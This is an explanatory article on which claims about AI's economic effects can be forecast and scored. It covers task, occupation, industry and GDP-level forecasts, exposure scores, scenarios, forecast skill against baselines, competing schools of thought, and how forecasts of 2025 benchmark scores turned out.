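# Which claims about AI's economic effects can be forecast, and at what level of aggregation

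## What counts as a forecast of AI's economic effects, and how it is scored

Forecasts of AI's economic effects predict how it will change output, productivity, jobs or wages by some later date. Government statisticians, central bank staff, academic economists and AI companies all make them, and some are already used in public budgeting. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, raised its productivity projection because of AI for the first time, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A lasting shift of 0.1 percentage point in yearly productivity growth changes the federal deficit by roughly $300 billion over ten years.

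Forecasts of AI's economic effects differ in their level of aggregation, or how finely the forecaster measures the outcome. The finest level is the single task, such as fixing a software bug. An occupation bundles many tasks, an industry employs people from many occupations, and the whole economy is the sum of its industries.

Each level has its own typical claims. For tasks, *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Board, cites the evaluation group METR's measure of the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that an AI model completes half the time. That length has doubled every several months, and at this pace models would handle a full workweek's task "within years". For occupations, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics's *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that the number of data scientists will grow 34.6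 percent from 2025 to 2035. For industries, the same release projects that AI adoption will help employment at computing infrastructure and data processing firms grow 25.1 percent, or 120,400 jobs. For the whole economy, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI professionals, members of the public and superforecasters, people with top measured records in past forecasting tournaments. The median forecast in every group was that gross domestic product would grow about 2.5 percent a year in the run-up to 2030.

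### Exposure scores, scenarios and estimates of the present

All four of those claims are about something that statisticians or testers measure, so someone can later compare the predicted number with the outcome. Much of what people call forecasting doesn't allow this comparison.

An exposure score measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. On the day it released its projections, BLS also sorted 831 occupations into four exposure categories, using three scores based on what AI could do and two based on records of actual use. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* warns that "An exposure category is not a forecast of employment growth or decline", and that the categories do not forecast wages, adoption or productivity either. They show only how exposed occupations are relative to one another. Highly exposed occupations can also grow. Soto and colleagues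 report that people use AI heavily in software development, and BLS expects computer and mathematical occupations to grow 7.3 percent by 2035, about twice the average for all occupations.

An exposure score becomes a forecast only when someone adds a rule, for example that highly exposed occupations will grow more slowly than the rest through 2030. Anything arbitrary in the score then carries over into the forecast. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* describes a test in which different AI models rated identical occupational information. The share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14 to 51 percent depending on the model, and higher exposure was associated with job losses under one model's ratings and with job gains under another's. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers*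 calls the scores "conjecture" rather than measurement, but considers them useful while better data are missing.

A scenario is a detailed description of a possible future, with no claim about how likely it is. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) worked through four scenarios for the US budget in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* In the mildest, productivity grows half a percentage point a year faster than CBO projects, and everyone's income rises in proportion. In the harshest, it grows a full point faster, the number of workers falls 6 percent, and the gains go to owners of capital. They declined to attach probabilities, so no outcome could show them to be wrong. They wanted to find out which policies would hold up across the four scenarios.

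A conditional forecast, which falls between a scenario and a plain forecast, predicts an outcome on the assumption that something else happens first. Karger and colleagues asked for these as well. The median economist expected GDP growth of 3.3 percent a year, instead of 2.5, if AI progress turned out "rapid", with systems surpassing people in most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Respondents had to imagine a panel of experts choosing which of three descriptions (slow, moderate or rapid) best matched the state of AI in 2030, and a capability counted only if AI could deliver it as cheaply and reliably as a person. If progress turns out "moderate", the 3.3 percent forecast cannot be scored. The economists' average probability for the rapid case, 14.0 percent, can be scored whatever happens, but a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was accurate, so scorers need a set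 of probabilities and outcomes.

Among claims that are not forecasts, estimates of the present look most like forecasts and are most often quoted as if they were. For the first quarter of 2026, MishTalk's *AI Provided Nearly All the GDP Growth in the First Quarter*, a commentator's blog post, credited AI-related spending with 1.52 points of 2.0 percent growth. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* (2026) cited Federal Reserve economists' estimate of 0.63 points, net of imports, out of 1.6 percent. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reported 0.73 points out of 2.1 percent from the same economists, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. AI's share of growth in a single past quarter ranged from about 35 to 76 percent across these accounts, which also used different growth rates. These estimates matter for forecasting because a prediction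 of AI's contribution would have to be scored against figures like them.

### Direction, ranking, size and date

One BLS projection combines four kinds of claim. BLS expects office and administrative support jobs to decline (direction), and to decline faster than any other major occupational group (ranking). It puts the decline at 4.0 percent, or 752,100 jobs (size), over the decade to 2035 (date).

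Events can confirm some parts of a forecast and refute others. Suppose office support employment falls 15 percent by 2029, more than in any other group. BLS would have the direction and ranking right but the size badly wrong. It would also have the date wrong, because the projected loss would have come years early. An employer or a training college might still have made good use of the forecast. BLS advises readers to focus more on the direction and relative size of its projected changes than on the precise values.

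Claims about direction need care, because some are easy to get right without any skill. In a decade when most occupations grow, a person who predicts growth for every one of them will be right most of the time. Meteorologists recognized this problem long ago. The online guide of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists, gives an invented year of daily rain forecasts in which 83 percent were correct. But 260 of the 365 days were dry, so forecasting "no rain" every day would have been correct 71 percent of the time.

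### Skill: beating a baseline

The remedy is to compare every forecast with a baseline, a simple forecast that any better method must beat. In weather the usual choices are the long-run average or "no change from the latest observation". In economics the natural baseline is that the past trend continues. Forecast skill is the extent to which a forecast's errors are smaller than the baseline's:

Skill = 1 − (forecast's mean squared error / baseline's mean squared error)

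The mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between prediction and outcome. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1. A skill of 0 means the forecast did as well as the baseline, and a negative skill, which has no lower limit, means it did worse.

An invented example with three occupations shows the arithmetic. All figures except the squared errors are percentage changes in employment over the forecast period.

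| Occupation | Outcome | Forecast | Forecast's squared error | Baseline | Baseline's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 | 64 | 10 | 100 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| C | −10 | −2 | 64 | 0 | 100 |
| Sum | | | 129 | | 209 |

Skill is 1 − 129/209, or about 0.38; dividing both sums by three to get the means would not change the ratio. The forecaster got every direction and the ranking right, but the sizes for A and C were each off by 8 points, and C's decline was five times as deep as predicted. The correlation between forecast and outcome, which measures how closely the two move together, is above 0.99 here, so a high correlation alone is poor evidence that the forecast sizes are right.

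The baseline also ranked the three occupations correctly, so the forecaster's ranking was no better than the past trend's. The forecaster did better on direction only for C, where the trend implied no change. Nearly all of the 0.38 comes from the forecaster's smaller errors on A and C, because squaring gives large errors most of the weight.

A skill score can depend heavily on the baseline. With a cruder baseline of no change in any occupation instead of the trend, the baseline's squared errors sum to 525 and the same forecast's skill rises to 0.75. A skill figure therefore means little without its baseline. When there are few cases, a single outcome can also change the score a good deal. If A had grown 5 percent instead of 20, the squared errors would have summed to 114 for the forecast and 134 for the baseline, and skill would have been only 0.15. The Joint Working Group's guide warns that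 skill scores can be unstable in small samples, and AI forecasts with known outcomes are still a small sample.

### Productivity, and the part of it that belongs to AI

Many forecasts about AI at the industry and whole-economy levels concern productivity, which has two main measures, labor productivity and total factor productivity (TFP). Labor productivity is output per hour worked, so a bakery that makes 1,000 loaves in 100 hours of work has a labor productivity of 10 loaves an hour. If the owner buys a second oven and the figure rises to 12, economists call the gain capital deepening, because each hour of work now has more equipment behind it. If the bakers then reorder their tasks and reach 13 with the same staff, hours and ovens, that gain is growth in TFP, the part of output growth that neither more labor nor more capital explains. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact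 on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025), a primer from the research organization RAND, adds labor quality as a further component, since more skilled or experienced workers also produce more per hour.

AI can work through any of these channels. A new data center counts as capital, while a firm that reorganizes around AI and gets more from the same inputs should show up in TFP. Economists calculate TFP as a residual, so it also includes any errors in measuring output and inputs. Sytsma points out that the national accounts treat much of what companies invest in redesigning processes and retraining staff for AI as a running cost, which can lower measured productivity before it rises.

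Labor productivity can also speed up without new technology. US labor productivity grew about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown 2.4 percent a year since 2022. Optimists attribute the speedup to AI and other new technologies. CSIS argues that firms kept more staff than they needed through 2020 and 2021 and then let hours fall, which raised output per hour. It cites a TFP series from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts for how hard people and machines are worked. That series grew 0.07 percent over the four quarters to early 2026, while labor productivity grew roughly 2.5 percent. The gap is evidence against a technology boom so far, though the unmeasured investment that Sytsma describes would also lower measured TFP. Anyone who forecast in 2022 that labor productivity would accelerate got the direction right, even if they were wrong about the cause.

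The attribution problem is the difficulty of working out how much of an observed change AI caused. Statisticians publish GDP growth, but they cannot observe the growth that would have occurred without AI. Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI will add 0.5 percentage points a year to growth, and growth comes in at 2.3 percent. The forecaster was exactly right if the economy would have grown 1.8 percent without AI, but AI added nothing if the economy would have grown 2.3 percent anyway. Choosing between these possibilities requires a model of the economy without AI, so the forecast's score depends on that model. Soto and colleagues describe one approach, which extends the pre-2023 trend in computer investment and counts everything above it as AI. They caution that the estimate becomes less reliable as other influences alter the trend. They also note that the national accounts have no line for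 AI and that economists have no agreed way of identifying it within the broader categories.

GDP data can be used to score CBO's growth forecast but not the AI effect assumed within it, because AI's contribution is not observed separately. Dynan and colleagues report that CBO projects that AI will add 0.1 percentage point a year to TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector over the coming decade. That sector is about three-quarters of the economy, so the direct effect on GDP growth is under a tenth of a point. CBO (2026) also included the effects of a large tax and spending law, higher tariffs, lower immigration and the end of a government shutdown. In January, CBO forecast growth of 2.9 percent for the first quarter of 2026, while Axios put the actual figure at 2.1 percent. Single quarters are volatile, but that miss is about ten times AI's assumed direct contribution.

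AI's effects are easier to attribute at lower levels of aggregation. In a task-level experiment, researchers give an AI tool to some workers and withhold it from others, then use the second group to estimate what would have happened without AI. They can't run such an experiment on a national economy.

### What can be checked before 2030

Most forecasts have no score yet, usually because their target dates are still in the future. BLS's current projections end in 2035. Karger and colleagues asked about 2030 and 2050, and the GDP figures for their shorter horizon will not be complete until early 2030.

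Early outcomes are a weak test of a forecast of AI's effects. CBO projected growth of 2.2 percent over 2026 and unemployment of 4.6 percent at the end of the year, and both figures can soon be checked. But its January account does not list generative AI as a support to growth until 2027 and 2028, so a hit or a miss for 2026 will mostly reflect tax law, trade and immigration. CBO's February budget outlook (CBO 2026) also places AI's contribution in the later years of the projection. BLS's employment projection for data scientists works out to about 3 percent growth a year, but BLS projects long-term structural change and does not promise an even path, so one slow year would be little evidence against it.

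Forecasters also revise their forecasts before the outcomes are known. BLS (2025) expected the number of software developers to grow 17.9 percent from 2023 to 2033, while BLS (2026) expected 15.8 percent growth from 2024 to 2034. The lower figure reflects a change of view and a slightly different decade, and it is not evidence that the earlier forecast was wrong. A fair test in 2033 has to use the original 17.9 percent, because substituting a later revision could make a forecaster look more accurate than they were.

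Soto and colleagues propose tracking the sequence that past general-purpose technologies followed, in which capabilities improve and costs fall, then firms invest and adopt, and finally productivity and employment change. A stall in investment or adoption would weaken the case for large gains by 2030 well before that year's GDP figures appear. Soto and colleagues also suggest comparing productivity in highly exposed sectors, such as finance and information, with productivity in construction or transportation. A widening gap could be an early sign of AI's effects, though these sectors may have been on different paths anyway. As of July 2026, trends in high-, medium- and low-exposure sectors had stayed fairly steady. The best forecasts to score now are older ones about investment, adoption and jobs whose target dates have passed.

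## Four views of what can be forecast

Few forecasts of AI's economic effects are old enough to score, so forecasters mostly argue about which kinds of claim to trust in advance. Many economists trust forecasts of totals such as GDP, and many people at AI companies trust trends in what AI can do. Researchers who score occupations by their exposure to AI tend to defend little beyond the resulting rankings, while some economists think only scenarios and close monitoring are defensible. These views overlap, and the economist Charles Jones has contributed to two of them.

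### Totals are the predictable part

Output per person in the United States has grown roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electricity, cars and computers each remade large parts of the economy. People who trust aggregate trends expect AI to follow the same pattern. *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones's essay on what would follow if machines could do every task a person can, starts from this record. Jones thinks growth may well accelerate, but expects "weak links" to slow this. A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because people still do the steps that the computer can't.

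Suppose a building permit takes 10 hours of staff time, 6 for paperwork and 4 for visiting the site. If software did the paperwork instantly and for free, each worker could issue 2.5 times as many permits. Better software couldn't raise that figure any further, because the site visit, the weak link, would still take 4 hours.

The blog post *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) describes an illustrative calculation by Jones for the whole economy. If AI replaced all cognitive labor, and that labor made up half of all economic inputs, GDP would rise by 19 percent. According to the post, changes of that size will probably take a few decades. Spread evenly over 20 years, 19 percent comes to about 0.9 percentage points of extra growth a year. MIT economist Daron Acemoglu gave a similar reason for caution in *AI and Growth*, a Kent Clark Center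 poll of economists, saying that developers need time to perfect applications and complex organizations need more time to adopt them.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10 percent a year "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years, although both economists believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, which is at least double the historical rate.

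One view is that readers should think about income levels before growth rates. At 2 percent a year, people are 35 percent richer after 15 years. At 4.7 percent, they are twice as rich. At 16.6 percent, they are ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. A slow start makes these levels harder to reach. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling incomes by year 15 would take growth of about 6 percent a year for the remaining ten.

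Moll and Imas concede that a textbook growth model can easily produce an explosion. In ordinary conditions each additional machine adds less than the one before, because there are only so many workers to use it. If machines can replace the workers, that limit disappears. They argue that the explosion depends on five assumptions:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines now make, instead of shifting their money to personal services, scarce land or other goods that are not fully automated.
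- Firms invest, and someone can afford to buy the output.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much of the value created.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

The strength of this argument depends on whether its five assumptions are independent. If they were, and each had a 70 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be 17 percent. But AI that could automate most jobs would probably automate much of research too, so their joint probability is higher than the product of their separate probabilities.

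Moll and Imas write that "we are not making a forecast", but Moll has bet on the question. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) says that the fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person grows at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a crash doesn't count. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho, so the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20 percent. The bet doesn't distinguish people who expect 2 percent growth from people who expect 9 percent.

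### What economists and superforecasters expect

The survey by Karger and colleagues shows how far other economists share this view. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the invited economists and AI experts completed it. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers because those who took part were younger and more often European than those invited.

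In the survey's slow scenario for 2030, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. The rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most tasks, adds robots that can help in any home or factory. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and respondents could assume that regulation or slow adoption would delay its use.

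| AI progress by 2030 | Economists' average probability | Economists' median forecast of yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% |
| No scenario assumed | | 2.5% |

Weighting the three growth forecasts by their probabilities gives 2.47 percent, almost exactly what the economists forecast without assuming a scenario. If the chance of rapid progress doubled to 28 percent, with the extra 14 points taken from the slow scenario, the weighted average would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. Economists can therefore expect large advances in AI and still forecast growth close to the 2.4 percent average of 2021 to 2025.

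Their forecast is close to the recent trend, but it is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, most of which were around 2 percent.

The differences grow with time. For 2045 to 2049, the median economist expects growth of 3.5 percent a year under rapid progress, against 4.0 percent for superforecasters and 5.3 percent for AI experts. US growth last averaged more than 3.5 percent over a decade in 1992–2001. The economists' forecasts imply that the US economy would be 25 percent larger in 2050 under rapid progress than in their unconditional forecast. They also expect rapid progress to reduce the share of adults working or looking for work from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly 10 million of the lost jobs to AI.

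In the written reasons that Karger and colleagues summarize, economists pointed to the decades that passed before electrification, cars and personal computers raised productivity. They also cited shortages of energy and chips, an aging population, trade wars and falling immigration. The fifth of respondents who expected the most growth tended to predict scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh all of these.

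The survey's design may have pulled answers toward the trend, because the forecasting screen displayed historical data prominently. However, the forecasts did not change much with beliefs about AI. A separate panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability, but Karger and colleagues found little difference in its economic forecasts.

### Capability trends are the predictable part

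People who extrapolate capability trends start from data such as METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. They think a trend that has held across many models and companies is better evidence than anyone's judgment about which obstacle will stop it.

Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) acknowledges significant uncertainty about the intercept, or how high the trend line sits. As long as growth stays exponential, even a large error in the intercept shifts the forecast date only modestly. Suppose that task length doubles every six months, and that the tests overstate what AI can do in an ordinary office by a factor of eight. Eight is three doublings, so the office is 18 months behind the tests.

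The doubling might not stay steady. Windows on Theory observes that people break long projects into shorter ones, as Andrew Wiles probably did in his seven years of work on Fermat's last theorem. An AI that can complete long enough tasks might therefore manage projects of any length. If AI also takes over AI research, progress could accelerate out of control, follow a steeper trend, get a one-time boost or get just enough help to keep its present pace. These possibilities lead to very different dates for the same capability.

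AI company leaders also expect the economy to follow the capability trend. Moll and Imas collect some of the growth rates they name. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that growth could reach 30 percent or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year. Jack Clark of Anthropic has argued that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under singularity-like conditions, though he called the prospect outlandish, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). These predictions agree on direction, but the growth rates differ by a factor of up to ten, so people who agree about the capability trend still disagree about output.

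*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) examines whether world output could grow more than 30 percent a year at some point before 2100. Growth per person in the leading economies has been constant for 150 years, but the historical argument for such rates relies on the last 10,000 years, over which growth in world output has accelerated greatly. Davidson explains both patterns with a feedback loop. For most of history, more output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output again. The loop weakened once richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, since an economy can use its output to build more machines that do the work of people.

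The economist Tamay Besiroglu argued in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, that accelerations of this order may be a historical norm, because farming societies probably grew much faster than hunter-gatherers, and industrial societies faster than both. Besiroglu also noted that many poorer countries have had double-digit growth while catching up. Those countries could copy existing technology from elsewhere, so their record is weak evidence about growth in the leading economies, but it does show that factories, roads and cities can expand that fast.

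Economic models can reproduce the acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes GATE, a model in which growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of them. GATE assumes a single planner who invests whatever is best for households in the long run. According to the economist Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the model's best level of AI investment for 2025 was about $25 trillion, while the five largest US cloud and technology companies spent about $448 billion on all capital projects that year.

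Some of the economists most open to explosive growth avoid strong predictions. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) weighed nine counterarguments, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and the pace of automation, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labor, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the probability at about 50 percent by 2100 if such AI exists, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast of the growth rate in the 2030s.

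### Exposure gives rankings, without amounts or dates

Researchers who score occupations make a narrower claim. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock had people judge whether access to a language model could cut the time for a task by at least half. In the version of the score that Karger and colleagues use, a task counts fully if the model alone could save that much time, and counts half if someone would first have to build software around the model. For example, an occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which three qualify with the model alone and four need extra software, scores 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

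The exposure score does not include dates, prices or employers' purchasing decisions, so its ranking of occupations can be right even if its defenders misjudge how fast companies adopt AI. If adoption runs at half the expected speed everywhere, every predicted amount shrinks, but an editor's work is still more exposed than a roofer's. BLS takes the same position on its own exposure categories.

Forecasters have to add assumptions to turn exposure into amounts, and their results vary widely. Acemoglu assumed in 2024 that AI could affect 20 percent of US tasks and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, which comes to 4.6 percent of all tasks. With labor cost savings of 27 percent on each automated task, and after allowing for labor's share of costs, he estimated that total factor productivity would rise by at most 0.71 percent over the decade,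 or 0.07 points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got a median of 0.68 points a year, about ten times as much. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* traces the gap to their different inputs.

Other conversions depend on thresholds. In the 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast, as Cunningham describes it, AI would probably replace jobs with at least 50 percent of their tasks exposed and assist jobs with 10 to 49 percent. A small change in the ratings of a few tasks can move a job from one group to the other.

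These examples support the view that exposure is a poor guide to amounts, but they don't show that it ranks job outcomes correctly. Karger and colleagues provide some evidence that it doesn't. In their survey, each respondent ranked 10 of 43 broad occupational groups by expected employment change from 2025 to 2030. Economists expected the strongest growth among personal service and care workers, health professionals and the military, and declines among clerks, machine operators and assemblers. Karger and colleagues found no relationship between these expectations and the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. The scores cover only language models, while employment also depends on aging, trade and factory robots. The economists' rankings are themselves forecasts, so the disagreement doesn't show which ranking is better.

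Anyone who wants to forecast a ranking also has to choose a score first, because the scores depend on which AI model rates the occupations.

### Only scenarios and close monitoring are defensible

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) begins with a path for AI capabilities from 2026 to 2030 and calculates what it would imply for outcomes including GDP, wages, unemployment and labor's share of income. In the model, AI automates a growing share of cognitive work, which raises productivity and pushes workers to look for jobs in other occupations. The three scenarios range from less than half a percentage point of extra growth by 2030 to growth of 15 percent a year.

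Korinek and colleagues present their model as "a structured way to compare possibilities" under different expectations about AI. They reason that nobody can reliably forecast the pace of AI, so the modeler should leave it open and work out the consequences of each pace. A person can then check whether their own beliefs fit together, for example whether the job losses they fear are compatible with the growth they expect. The researchers tried this with a survey of US adults. Views varied widely, and the median answers fitted the middle scenario.

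Some readers infer probabilities from the scenarios, however. Moll and Imas support their skepticism by noting that growth reaches double digits only in the "extreme" scenario. This helps their case only if "extreme" also means unlikely, which the model can't establish. A range this wide is also hard to act on. CBO has to put a single growth path in its budget projections, and a training college has to decide how many places to offer next year.

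Monitoring answers part of that complaint by narrowing the range as data arrive. For example, Soto and colleagues have a plan to track investment and adoption before productivity. Other researchers follow the labor market. In a 2025 evaluation that Karger and colleagues cite, Martha Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations had been broadly stable. Monitoring still involves some prediction, because anyone who picks a few indicators to watch is assuming that AI's effects will appear there first.

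### Whether the disagreement is about AI or the economy

Published forecasts of the extra yearly growth from AI in Cunningham's collection range from 0.07 percentage points (Acemoglu) to 30 points (the GATE model). Most of the economists' estimates are below 3 points.

The entries are not all forecasts in the same sense. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, said in a comment quoted by Cunningham that "i don't personally predict" 30 percent average growth in the United States over the next ten years. An entry of 18 points comes from a scenario by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines can do all work within 20 years. The entries are also not independent. The Bank for International Settlements based its assumption of 1.5 points a year partly on the Goldman Sachs estimate, and economists at the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund adapted Acemoglu's method. Counting how many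 forecasts fall near a number therefore exaggerates the evidence for it.

Cunningham concluded, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger and colleagues quote this line and test it. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's low, middle and high forecasts, then divided the total spread in forecasts of 2030 GDP growth by source. Individual economists' own uncertainty accounted for about 84 percent of the spread, disagreement over growth within a given AI scenario for 16.1 percent, and disagreement over how likely the scenarios were for only 0.3 percent. They conclude that economists disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

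The 0.3 percent needs careful interpretation. Economists' median forecasts for slow and rapid progress are only 1.3 points apart, so even strong disagreement about the pace of AI can add little to the spread. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people who imagine "rapid" progress may have different AI systems in mind. Some of what looks like disagreement about economics could then be disagreement about AI.

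Cunningham's conclusion and the survey result can also both be true, since Cunningham compared economists with AI insiders and the 0.3 percent describes differences among economists. But the AI experts in the survey gave a median forecast of 3.7 percent growth to 2030 under rapid progress, close to the economists' 3.3 percent and far below the rates named by Amodei and Aschenbrenner, two of the most prominent insiders.

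Discussion has not produced agreement either. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held with 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts. One question was the probability that the world economy would grow more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. Participants read one another's arguments, and the institute offered rewards for predicting the other group's answers. The median superforecaster went from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, while the median AI expert began and ended at 25 percent, so the gap grew from fivefold to tenfold.

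The institute then tried an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on the question that divides them. Over two months, 22 people with opposing views on AI each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarize the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts did not converge.

The Asterisk essay, whose author is skeptical of explosive growth, blames weak arguments. Someone who gives explosive growth a 5 percent chance needs evidence about six times likelier in a world heading for it than in one that isn't before moving to 25 percent. Models rarely provide evidence that strong. The essay cites a 2026 model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which growth exceeds 20 percent under some assumptions and continues as usual under others. People choose between those assumptions based on what they already believe about how economies change. The tournament's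 question may not be resolved until 2100.

### Where the views part

People who extrapolate capabilities depend most on task trends continuing, because a stall would undermine their forecasts at every higher level of aggregation. A continued trend would not settle the question in their favor, because Moll and Imas already expect AI to keep improving quickly and dispute the step from capable machines to total output. Evidence linking the trend to the use of AI at work would be more informative.

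Forecasters also disagree about whether errors cancel when they add tasks up to jobs and whole economies. Independent errors tend to cancel, as when an overestimate for accountants offsets an underestimate for nurses. Errors that affect the whole calculation don't cancel, so if Acemoglu's 23 percent adoption rate is too low, adding more occupations won't correct it.

The dispute over exposure is about what happens to employment after AI speeds up a task. An employer may need fewer people, or lower prices may attract enough new customers that it needs more. Both outcomes are consistent with a high exposure score, so a ranking that correctly identifies the work AI affects can still be wrong about employment.

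For totals, the 150-year record supports expecting the trend to continue, but the 10,000-year record suggests that trends can break. People who trust forecasts of totals also disagree about the size of any change. The median economist in the survey expects growth of 2.5 percent a year to 2030, while Moll and Imas suggest 4 to 5 percent as a baseline over a longer period. Over five years, the economy would grow by 13 percent at an annual rate of 2.5 percent and by 25 percent at 4.5 percent.

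## Forecasts of what AI can do and how much time it saves

Several forecasts about single tasks can already be checked against results. Most concern benchmarks, the fixed sets of test problems on which researchers score AI models. A few concern the time people save by using AI in real work. Economists need the time saved to estimate AI's effect on productivity. Acemoglu's estimate, for example, assumes a 27 percent saving in labor costs on each automated task. But forecasters have a longer record with benchmark scores, which are much easier to collect because they require no workers or control group.

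### The 2025 survey

In late 2024 AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited people to forecast five benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI analyzed the 421 participants' forecasts. AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and X posts, so they were far from a random sample. About 73 percent of participants reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and half of all participants expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

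OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised two of the starting scores sharply.

| Benchmark | Type of problem | Starting score, before and after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning engineering, such as tuning a model | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real faults in Python software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
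| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer chores, such as adding page numbers | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard math problems with checkable answers | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the starting code's performance and 1 matches a human expert's, so a model that outperforms the expert scores above 1.

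Every score rose, but almost anyone would have predicted that, so getting the direction right is no evidence of skill. The sizes of the gains are better evidence. The median forecasts for the four percentage benchmarks have a skill score of about 0.88 against a baseline of no change from the scores after o3, though that baseline is easy to beat when scores climb every year. On SWE-bench Verified, where models had less room to improve, the median forecast missed by 7.1 points and the no-change baseline by 9.2. The median forecasts also correctly ranked OSWorld first and Cybench second in points gained.

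AI Digest's pooled forecast for FrontierMath was less impressive than it looks, because two errors largely cancelled. The median answer given before o3 was announced was about 30 points below the eventual outcome, and *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3 had already passed that median before 2025 began. People who answered after the announcement overreacted, and their median was about 10 points too high.

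Cybench was the one large miss, at 20 points. Epoch AI found two likely reasons in the written explanations that a few dozen respondents gave for their forecasts. Some argued that the benchmark was hard but did not extend the trend in its scores. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a model that does well in hacking competitions could attract unwelcome scrutiny. Their forecasts therefore depended on what companies would disclose as well as on what the models could do.

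Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. They expected companies to tune their models for the benchmark, which features in many product announcements, and they expected scores to climb quickly to about 90 percent. Epoch AI found the shortfall puzzling because 87 percent of the problems had been solved by at least one of the many models it had tested. For OSWorld, Epoch AI first put the outcome at 66.3 percent and later corrected it to 72.6, which doubled the forecasters' error. OSWorld's maintainers had also replaced most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting score and the outcome come from different versions of the test.

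Respondents could add a range that they were 80 percent sure would contain the outcome. If they judged their uncertainty well, about 80 percent of the ranges would have contained it. The share was 87 percent for both RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86 percent for OSWorld, 77 percent for FrontierMath and 70 percent for Cybench. It was 58 percent for AI companies' revenue, which respondents underestimated by about half.

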